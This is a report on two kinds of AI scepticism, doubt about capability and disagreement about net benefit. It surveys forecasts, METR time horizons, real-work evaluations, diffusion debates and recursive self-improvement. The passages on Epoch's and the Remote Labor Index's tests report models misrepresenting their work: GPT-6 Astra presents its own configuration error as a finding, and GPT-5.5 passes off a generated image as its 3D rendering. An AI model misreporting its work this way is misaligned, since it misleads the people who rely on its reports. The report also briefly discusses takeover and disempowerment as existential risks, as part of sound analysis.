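# Capability scepticism and net-benefit disagreement about advanced AI

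## What are the two questions, and how do they differ?

Capability scepticism is doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will be as transformative as others claim. Net-benefit disagreement is disagreement about whether AI's overall effect will be good or bad, whatever its size. In everyday speech, people call both scepticism. One person who says "I am sceptical about AI" means that it will not amount to much, that the products disappoint, that the investment will never pay off, and that in twenty years people will think of it as one more kind of office software. Another person who says the same thing means that AI will have a large effect and that it will be bad. This second person's view of how much AI will change the world is closer to that of the most enthusiastic executive at an AI company than to the first person's.

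The journalist Casey Newton divided AI sceptics into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. Benjamin Riley replied with a longer list in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) counted at least nine groups in Riley's list.

The same confusion appears in arguments about catastrophe. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that most people who say advanced AI will turn out fine are really arguing that it will never become so advanced. This is his impression of his opponents, and nobody has measured how common the argument is. But he reasonably asks people who expect AI to matter about as much as the internet, and who would worry if it came to matter far more, to say so, so that both sides know what they are arguing about.

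### Capability, impact and net effect

A claim about what AI will do to the world has three linked parts. Capability is what AI systems can do. Impact is how much they change the world, whether for better or worse. Net effect is the balance of benefits and harms. Capability scepticism is doubt about capability or impact, while net-benefit disagreement is about net effect.

Driverless taxis show that a technology can be capable and still have little impact. In the spring of 2025 Waymo was already selling rides in Phoenix and San Francisco in cars that needed no human intervention. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a monthly forecasting survey of 339 experts, put Waymo's business at about 36,000 rides a day, or about a quarter of one per cent of the roughly 13.6 million daily ride-hailing trips in the United States. Impact also depends on diffusion,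 the spread of a technology into actual use, which here requires someone to build the cars, cities to allow them and passengers to ride in them. Neither figure measures whether the country is better off, which depends on crashes, fares and what happens to the drivers.

The panel's organisers separated capability from use quite strictly. In their progress scenarios, a capability can exist even if nobody has bought it. Some system only has to be able to do the task about as reliably as the people who do it for a living, and the computing must cost no more than a suitable professional's salary for the same time.

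This report covers doubts about capability and doubts about impact together partly because people who hold one often hold the other, and a single forecast can rest on both. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that realistic near-term adoption of AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). As Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) summarise the reasoning in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, most of the tasks exposed to AI are of low value, or AI cannot yet do them reliably, or both. The point about reliability concerns capability, while the low value of the tasks would limit AI's impact even if it did them perfectly.

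Karger and colleagues argue that forecasts of AI's economic effects are unavoidably joint forecasts of capability and diffusion, and that discussions often merge three questions: whether capabilities will advance, how the economy will respond if they do, and what policy should follow. They don't separately list the question of whether the result would be good, though choosing a policy requires some answer to it.

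Net effect is the hardest of the three links to judge, because the answer depends on what AI is compared with and on the reader's values, and people seldom state either. AI could be compared with no AI, with slower AI, or with the same AI in the hands of a rival country. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists forecast that if AI progress is rapid, the US economy will be growing by 3.5% a year in 2050 and the richest tenth of households will hold 80% of all wealth. Two readers with different values could accept both figures and still disagree about whether to welcome that future.

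The question of net effect also arises when AI's impact is not large. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, the technology critic Molly White grants that AI tools are "kind of useful" but doubts that they are useful enough to justify the harm.

### As transformative as whose claim?

A capability sceptic doubts a particular claim about AI, so it matters which one. Karger and colleagues compare several. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The same year, an analysis using the Wharton Budget Model, an economic model from the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075. These claims concern different quantities, but they plainly describe different economic futures.

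The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade in the countries most exposed to it. After ten years, output per hour of work would be roughly 4% to 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. Someone who accepts this estimate is a sceptic compared with Amodei but an enthusiast compared with the Wharton projection. The experts whom Murphy and colleagues surveyed also held intermediate views. The median expert expected far slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did, but on most questions faster progress than the general public did.

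Even if AI is overhyped, we can't infer much from that about how large its effects will be. For example, a sceptic could be right that AI will never cure all disease, and AI could still change the world more than electricity did.

### Transformative AI and the Technological Richter Scale

Two measures of AI's impact recur in this debate. The older is "transformative AI", a term from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system without consciousness or many human abilities would qualify if its effects were large enough.

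Karnofsky found that this left a lot to judgement and added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets any one of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people.
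- It is a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and is itself the main driver of such a transition.

The detailed definition, which is about jobs, concerns only capability, while the rough definition concerns only impact. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but conceded that neither strictly implies the other. A sceptic about impact doubts that machines able to do most jobs would change the world as much as it changed after 1800.

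The bar for transformative AI is also higher than many readers suppose. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than any other, including those that accompanied the Black Death and both world wars.

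Nate Silver, the American statistician best known for election forecasts, proposed a newer and finer scale in the book *On the Edge*. His Technological Richter Scale, modelled on the earthquake scale, has ten levels. The lower ones range from a half-formed thought in the shower to a leading brand of windscreen wipers, and the argument about AI concerns levels 6 to 10. The short names below are those that Murphy and colleagues gave their panel, except for level 10. Its name, "technology of the epoch", was used later by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel. The examples are Silver's, as Mowshowitz quotes them.

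| Level | Short name | What it means | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Technology of the year | Disrupts its own field, with some ripples beyond | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Measurably affects people's everyday lives | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Disrupts society broadly | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
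| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Changes the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | Alters the fate of the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position, or another form of "technological singularity" |

Murphy and colleagues list the Industrial Revolution at level 9, so transformative AI corresponds to level 9 and above. Electricity and the internet rank below that level.

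The scale is logarithmic. A magnitude 7 earthquake is ten times as powerful as a magnitude 6 and about ten times as rare, and Silver intends both features to apply to his scale. Someone who expects AI to reach level 9 therefore expects about a hundred times as much impact as someone who expects level 7. Averaging levels can mislead for the same reason. If a forecaster gives even odds to level 7 and level 9, the average level is 8. But if level 7 counts as 1 unit of impact and level 9 as 100, the average impact is 50.5 units, about five times that of a level 8. These units are invented for illustration. Murphy and colleagues describe the scale as roughly logarithmic, call their question about it inherently subjective, and will never score the answers.

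The scale measures the size of a technology's effect, whether good or bad. Level 9 includes both nuclear weapons and the printing press, and level 10 could mean either paradise or the end of human control. Silver gives separate odds of good and bad outcomes for each level. His forecast in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, covered only the size and timing of AI's effect: a 25% chance that it is enormous and comes fairly soon, a 25% chance that it is enormous but comes a decade or more from now, and a 50% chance that AI matters more than the internet or the automobile without fundamentally reshaping human dynamics.

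Murphy and colleagues asked their panel about AI's "net impact on human society", with answer options that differed only in the size of the impact. Some respondents may have read "net impact" as benefits minus harms. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel answered the Richter question again, along with a separate question on whether AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive or negative.

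### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A driver going to the airport tomorrow expects the trip to take 90 minutes if it snows and 40 if it stays dry. Each of these is a conditional forecast because it assumes a particular kind of weather. The driver thinks snow has a 20% chance, so the unconditional forecast, which weights each conditional forecast by its probability, is 50 minutes (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40). The passenger also expects 50 minutes, but thinks snow has a 50% chance and would lengthen the trip only to 60 minutes (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40). They disagree about how likely snow is and how much it would slow traffic, but someone who heard only their totals would miss both disagreements.

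Forecasts about AI hide things in the same way, so Karger and colleagues asked each respondent for two kinds. The first were unconditional (or "all-things-considered") forecasts of economic measures such as growth. The second were forecasts of the same measures under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, along with the probability of each scenario. In freelance programming, for example, AI under slow progress can handle about half of the jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress it can handle almost all jobs of up to five days, and under rapid progress no human freelancer can outperform it. The organisers told respondents that the scenarios describe capability and that adoption might lag. A forecast conditional on rapid progress therefore holds capability fixed, so any remaining disagreement is about diffusion and its consequences.

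Many of these surveys include superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. Murphy and colleagues use the term for anyone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and for top performers on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Later research found that the tournament group stayed accurate over several years. But their record is in geopolitics, and it is much less certain how well their skill carries over to forecasting a technology's effects decades from now.

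### Existential catastrophe

The most serious forecasts concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Such an outcome is by definition both very large in impact and bad, so a probability of existential catastrophe is a forecast about capability, impact and net effect together.

Definitions of existential catastrophe differ on borderline cases. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and adds that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. An older definition by Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), defines it as an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilisation could realistically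 take. Carlsmith counts the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as such an event, but allows that one could question this. Someone who thought AI would be a good successor to humanity might well disagree with him.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) from a disaster that humanity recovers from. A disaster that leaves a few thousand survivors is not extinction, though it may be collapse. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without any disaster.

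This makes survey figures hard to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a 2026 survey, defines a "major catastrophe" as one that kills more than 10% of the world's population. A plague that killed one person in five would qualify, but it would not be existential if humanity recovered within a century or two. A slow, permanent loss of human control in which nobody died would be existential on Carlsmith's definition but would not be included in the survey's figure.

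## What do capability sceptics doubt, and how have their doubts fared?

Capability sceptics doubt different steps between the creation of a new AI model and large changes in the world. Some doubt that current methods will keep producing better models. Some doubt that a model with high test scores can do real work. Others accept that models are competent, or soon will be, but doubt that people will adopt them quickly. Some doubt that intelligence beyond the human level would bring much more power over the world than people already have.

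Evidence against one of these doubts often does not weaken the others. If a model proves a famous theorem, we learn a good deal about the model but almost nothing about whether insurance offices will reorganise their work around it.

### Will current methods keep improving?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is one of the longest-standing critics of current AI methods. He focuses on large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Marcus argues that this training captures which words tend to go together but doesn't build a dependable model of what the words refer to. In his view, this is why a language model does well on cases that resemble its training data, fails unpredictably on cases that don't, and states invented facts as fluently as real ones. He thinks scaling, or using more data and computing power, makes these failures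 rarer but doesn't remove their cause. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus added that the "scaling laws" linking a model's size to its performance are only observed regularities and might stop holding at any time. He favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

This argument contains a forecast, that progress will stall, and a diagnosis, that unreliability is built in. They have fared differently.

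The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

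The horizon's doubling time has been getting shorter, whereas it would be getting longer if methods were running out. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 and about 131 days since 2023. By November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at about 110 days.

The trend in time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The reanalysis also could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks,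 which would bias the trend as well. Single estimates had also become noisy on METR's older tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66.

The year's results in mathematics don't depend on any such estimate. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for a computer. One problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the time required must grow essentially as the square of the list's length, and the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The other problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. These results won't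 make software noticeably faster. They matter here because an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. Since the standard assumption was that no such method existed, the model can't have found the answer by repeating its training data.

In November, AI also contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Other mathematical records owed more to persistence than to new ideas. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reported that AI-assisted searches had raised the record "rank" of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

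So the forecast of a stall was wrong, at least for work of this kind. Whether that refutes Marcus's view of the methods depends partly on what "current methods" means. Developers have made text predictors larger, but they also train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The models also run other software as they work. Someone who doubted only that predicting more text would be enough could therefore accept the whole record of 2026 without changing their view.

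Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so progress might be slower on tasks where it can't. The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of capability and found it in three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress on tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. METR's November update included a few such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these results are evidence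 that progress on such tasks is slower, not that it has stopped.

Marcus's diagnosis of unreliability has held up better than the forecast. He repeats it in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) and cites studies in which companies saw little return on their spending. He grants that "there is an argument that things are improving" but replies that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. He has made this financial argument since August 2023, and it could be correct even if models improve every year. Investors seem to disagree, since Anthropic's shares went on sale in what Newsroom America called a blockbuster offering. But a share price reflects what buyers expect a company to earn, and Marcus's complaint is that the profits have not arrived.

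Other critics say that companies oversell the achievements. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender made this case in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' near?", 2026), published in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They argue that experts who examined the year's mathematical breakthroughs found them less novel than they had seemed. Gebru and Bender wrote before the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is much harder to criticise in this way.

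Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, an objection that no result could answer. The term covers protein-folding software, chess programs, machine translation and chatbots, and grouping them makes it sound as if one technology can do all of this. This is a fair warning against treating success in one field as progress in every other. It applies less to the time horizon or the proofs, because these are results for particular language models.

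### Do high test scores mean competence at real work?

A sceptic can accept every benchmark result and still doubt that the models could do a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why a model's scores can differ from its usefulness. Test designers often calibrate benchmarks to separate new models from older ones, rather than to compare models with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests.

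METR's chart is an obvious target for this doubt because so many people have treated it as a forecast about employment. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart with the suggestion, often explicit, that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But a 27-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks from METR's set that take a person 27 hours, and most employers would want a higher success rate. The tasks are also mostly in software and come with clear instructions and a way to check the result, so the horizon doesn't show that a model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours.

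Epoch AI's staff tested the doubt by giving models tasks they regularly do in their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the work by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This 17-point gap suggests that benchmarks are not a reliable guide to this kind of work.

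A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model has done 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected the work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it. Someone would have to find and fix each mistake, and some were hard to spot. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could use, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In the November round, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better work by people.

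Not all of the results favour the sceptic. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch had also dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the headline result will always be based on tasks that models fail.

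Epoch is a single small organisation with unusual work, whereas the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed together, covers a much wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8% less than a year later. The best model still failed to match the professional on about five projects in six, but the success rate had risen more than sixfold.

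The same study found two problems with simpler ways of measuring real work. An automated judge, built for the study and tuned on older models, gave roughly the right success rate for those models but accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when human judges accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 presented a picture from an image generator as a rendering of its 3D model of a bathroom, which a judge could catch only by opening the model and looking at its geometry. The second problem is that METR's time-horizon method assumes that work which takes people longer is harder for AI, and this was not true of the freelance projects. The models still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

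OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, highlights its main results. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, did well at checking on training runs, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). A success rate near one half on tasks of two to four hours suggests a time horizon of roughly that length, or about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, but a gap that large is hard to explain as noise.

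The writer Ramez Naam makes much more of the gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses a stricter standard of 80% success and compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. One such extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would put the real figure at about 12 minutes. Part of this difference comes from the extrapolation, since METR's own 27 hours is for 50% success, and a horizon at 80% is always shorter. Naam also considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. This objection is serious at the 80% standard, because no system could reach 80% on tasks of a given length if more than a fifth of them can't be done as set.

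Even after allowing generously for these problems, sceptics are right to doubt test scores. Benchmarks overstate what models can do unsupervised, especially in work that calls for judgement. But results on real work are improving too, so a sceptic who relies on this gap needs a reason to think it will last.

### Does competence spread quickly into use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the leading advocates of the view that AI will spread slowly. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and have since restated it in their newsletter, which now has the same name. They reject the label of sceptic. They compare AI to electricity, which is at level 8 on Silver's scale, and say this could count as a sceptical view only inside the Silicon Valley bubble.

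Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that a long causal chain runs from what AI can do to what it does to society. AI's benefits and harms arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed. They divide the chain into four stages and argue that each has its own speed limits. First, developers invent a more capable model. Second, they have to build it into products that people want. Nearly a year after the first "thinking" models came out, hardly anyone was using them, and use jumped only when ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically. Third, individuals have to learn how to use the products, and OpenAI now sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere do so. Fourth, organisations and laws have to change, often through collective action that no single user can bring about. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the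 obvious drawbacks of failing to modernise it.

The limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases. Driverless cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of them on the road until earlier versions had proved safe.

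News about capability should therefore hardly affect this view. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor told new readers that they might have misunderstood it. The two had predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. By the same reasoning, METR's chart and the year's proofs don't count against their view.

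The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more intelligent than people within a few years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can start using ChatGPT immediately, and in one study 76% of doctors said they used it for clinical decisions. Another study found that adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. According to the reply, AI can spread this way because it is general and in some respects similar to a person, so people can fit it into their work as they would a new assistant.

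Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this, noting that some 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study behind those figures estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could use a chatbot to produce a tariff policy in one sitting.

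Both sides can therefore accept the same adoption figures and disagree about what they mean. National statistics are a better test, because slow diffusion should show up as a small effect on the whole economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years and doesn't suggest that AI has transformed how Americans work. But it can't show which modest estimate is right, because the gain Acemoglu expects would be too small to see in a single year's figures, and even the OECD's larger one would be hard to detect.

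Economic growth looks more dramatic, but growth from investment in AI shows only that companies expect AI to spread, not whether they are right. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), and the government's upward revision reflected business investment in AI as well as consumer spending. A new data centre adds to measured output during construction, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it.

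The employment figures are the hardest to reconcile with an expectation of slow change. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, which is roughly what one would expect if firms were using AI to avoid filling posts.

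The authors name AI only as a possible cause, and the timing gives some reason for caution. The decline began about five months after ChatGPT's release, when language models were far less able than they are now and few firms could have reorganised around them. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Even Marcus, who has every reason to publicise AI's harms, calls the effects on employment "more modest than some people expected" in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026).

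The doubt about diffusion still holds for the economy as a whole, although individuals took up AI very quickly. The white-collar figures could change that if researchers can separate AI's effect from the other causes.

### Does greater intelligence give great power?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI's impact should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Many forecasts of enormous impact assume that AI far more intelligent than people could do almost anything, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider intelligence poorly defined and think it can't be measured on a single scale, least of all across species. People today have far more power than their ancestors did because they have better tools and institutions, not better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they expect advances in AI to often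 increase what people can do as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many tasks leave little room for greater intelligence to help. Computers play chess much better than people because enormous amounts of calculation help. An election depends on events nobody can foresee, so some error will remain however clever the forecaster is. Narayanan and Kapoor think skilled people's forecasts are already close to as accurate as possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

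The AI Futures Project accepts that every task has some limit but questions why that limit should lie at the human level. Philip Tetlock's research identified superforecasters who did better than the professional pundits whom an observer in the 1980s might have considered the best possible forecasters, and later methods of combining many people's forecasts did better still. The project responds to the claim that intelligence is ill-defined by comparing intelligence to size. People can argue about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger, and the project argues that a sufficiently large difference in intelligence would be just as clear.

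Narayanan and Kapoor responded that this largely missed their point. They expect forecasters to improve with better data, training and tools, including AI, and never said that biology fixes human ability. They claim that forecasting needs fairly little computation, so a good team with simple tools can come close to the best achievable accuracy. This makes the prediction harder to test than it first appears, because to refute it an AI would have to beat a trained team with its own software, not just unaided forecasters.

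Experiments have already cast some doubt on the prediction about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against the donor's interests, so the donation result does not quite match the case Narayanan and Kapoor described. But the findings are evidence against the idea that skilled people are already near the limit of persuasion.

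In computer security, ability may turn into power without waiting for slow institutions, since an attacker doesn't need the victim to adopt anything. In October Marcus wrote about a wave of hacks that some people were calling "Black October" and agreed with the chief executive of Salesforce that it was a "code red". Gebru and Bender, by contrast, had argued that the real problem in the summer's hacking incidents was poor security, and that talk of a "rogue" model shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They could be right about every incident, but a system able to exploit poor security would still be powerful because poor security is so common.

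None of this tests the general doubt, because no AI system yet outperforms people in every domain. An advantage in persuasion or hacking is still much less than the power to transform an economy.

### What if AI speeds up AI research?

The AI Futures Project's main answer to both slow diffusion and limited power is that AI will improve itself. It argues that this will start inside the AI companies, where the barriers to adoption are lowest because staff are skilled users of AI, there are few regulations, and the companies already use their latest models. As the models take over more of the research, progress speeds up and produces better models, which speed it up further. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. The resulting systems could then help to remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

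The same argument is meant to answer the objection that learning from the real world is slow. Driverless cars needed decades of practice, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and the AI Futures Project infers that the cars were slow because AI learns inefficiently from data. If AI research improves that efficiency, the limit will be temporary. The project's members don't expect a sudden jump, but they argue that continuous progress can still be dangerously steep.

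Some evidence now bears on the first part of this argument. METR's staff used internal data and interviews to investigate how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They also found that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

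Outsiders can't check much of the evidence on AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. The public case rests largely on an index of benchmark scores, so the doubt about test scores applies to it too. A company could double its pace on benchmarks without doubling its pace towards systems that can do research unaided.

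OpenAI's evidence supports the same conclusion, with more reservations. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. It also wrote that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments. It added that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR and Epoch found models weakest at these kinds of work.

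Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they should have been more explicit about self-improvement in the original essay. They had thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and METR's assessment makes that view look less secure. But their main argument never depended on self-improvement. The obstacles they have in mind lie outside the AI system, in hospitals, courts and regulators, and no improvement in its technical design would remove them. Consistent with this argument, Kapoor responded to METR's November update by welcoming the more creative tests and saying much more work was needed. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

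The step from faster AI research to faster change everywhere else remains untested. Narayanan and Kapoor are developing the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a set of agent tests, to detect when AI becomes capable enough to transform particular fields. They accept that their claims about outside barriers will then be much harder to sustain. They also think that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

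## Why do people who expect AI to transform the world disagree about whether that will be good?

Suppose the capability sceptics are wrong, and AI systems outperform people at almost every intellectual task within a few years. Suppose also that slow institutions don't stop these systems from changing the world. People who expect this still disagree about whether it would be good. They disagree about facts, such as how hard it is to give an AI system the goals its developers intend, and about values, such as how much risk of extinction to accept for a cure for cancer. They also differ in which alternative they compare AI's arrival with.

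Two well-known positions come from people who roughly agree about how powerful AI will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote one long essay about AI's benefits in 2024 and another about its risks in January 2026.

### What the two sides claim

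Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. "It" is superintelligence, an AI smarter and more capable than humans. As Mowshowitz spells out in *Book Review*, the claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. Mowshowitz would put "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees.

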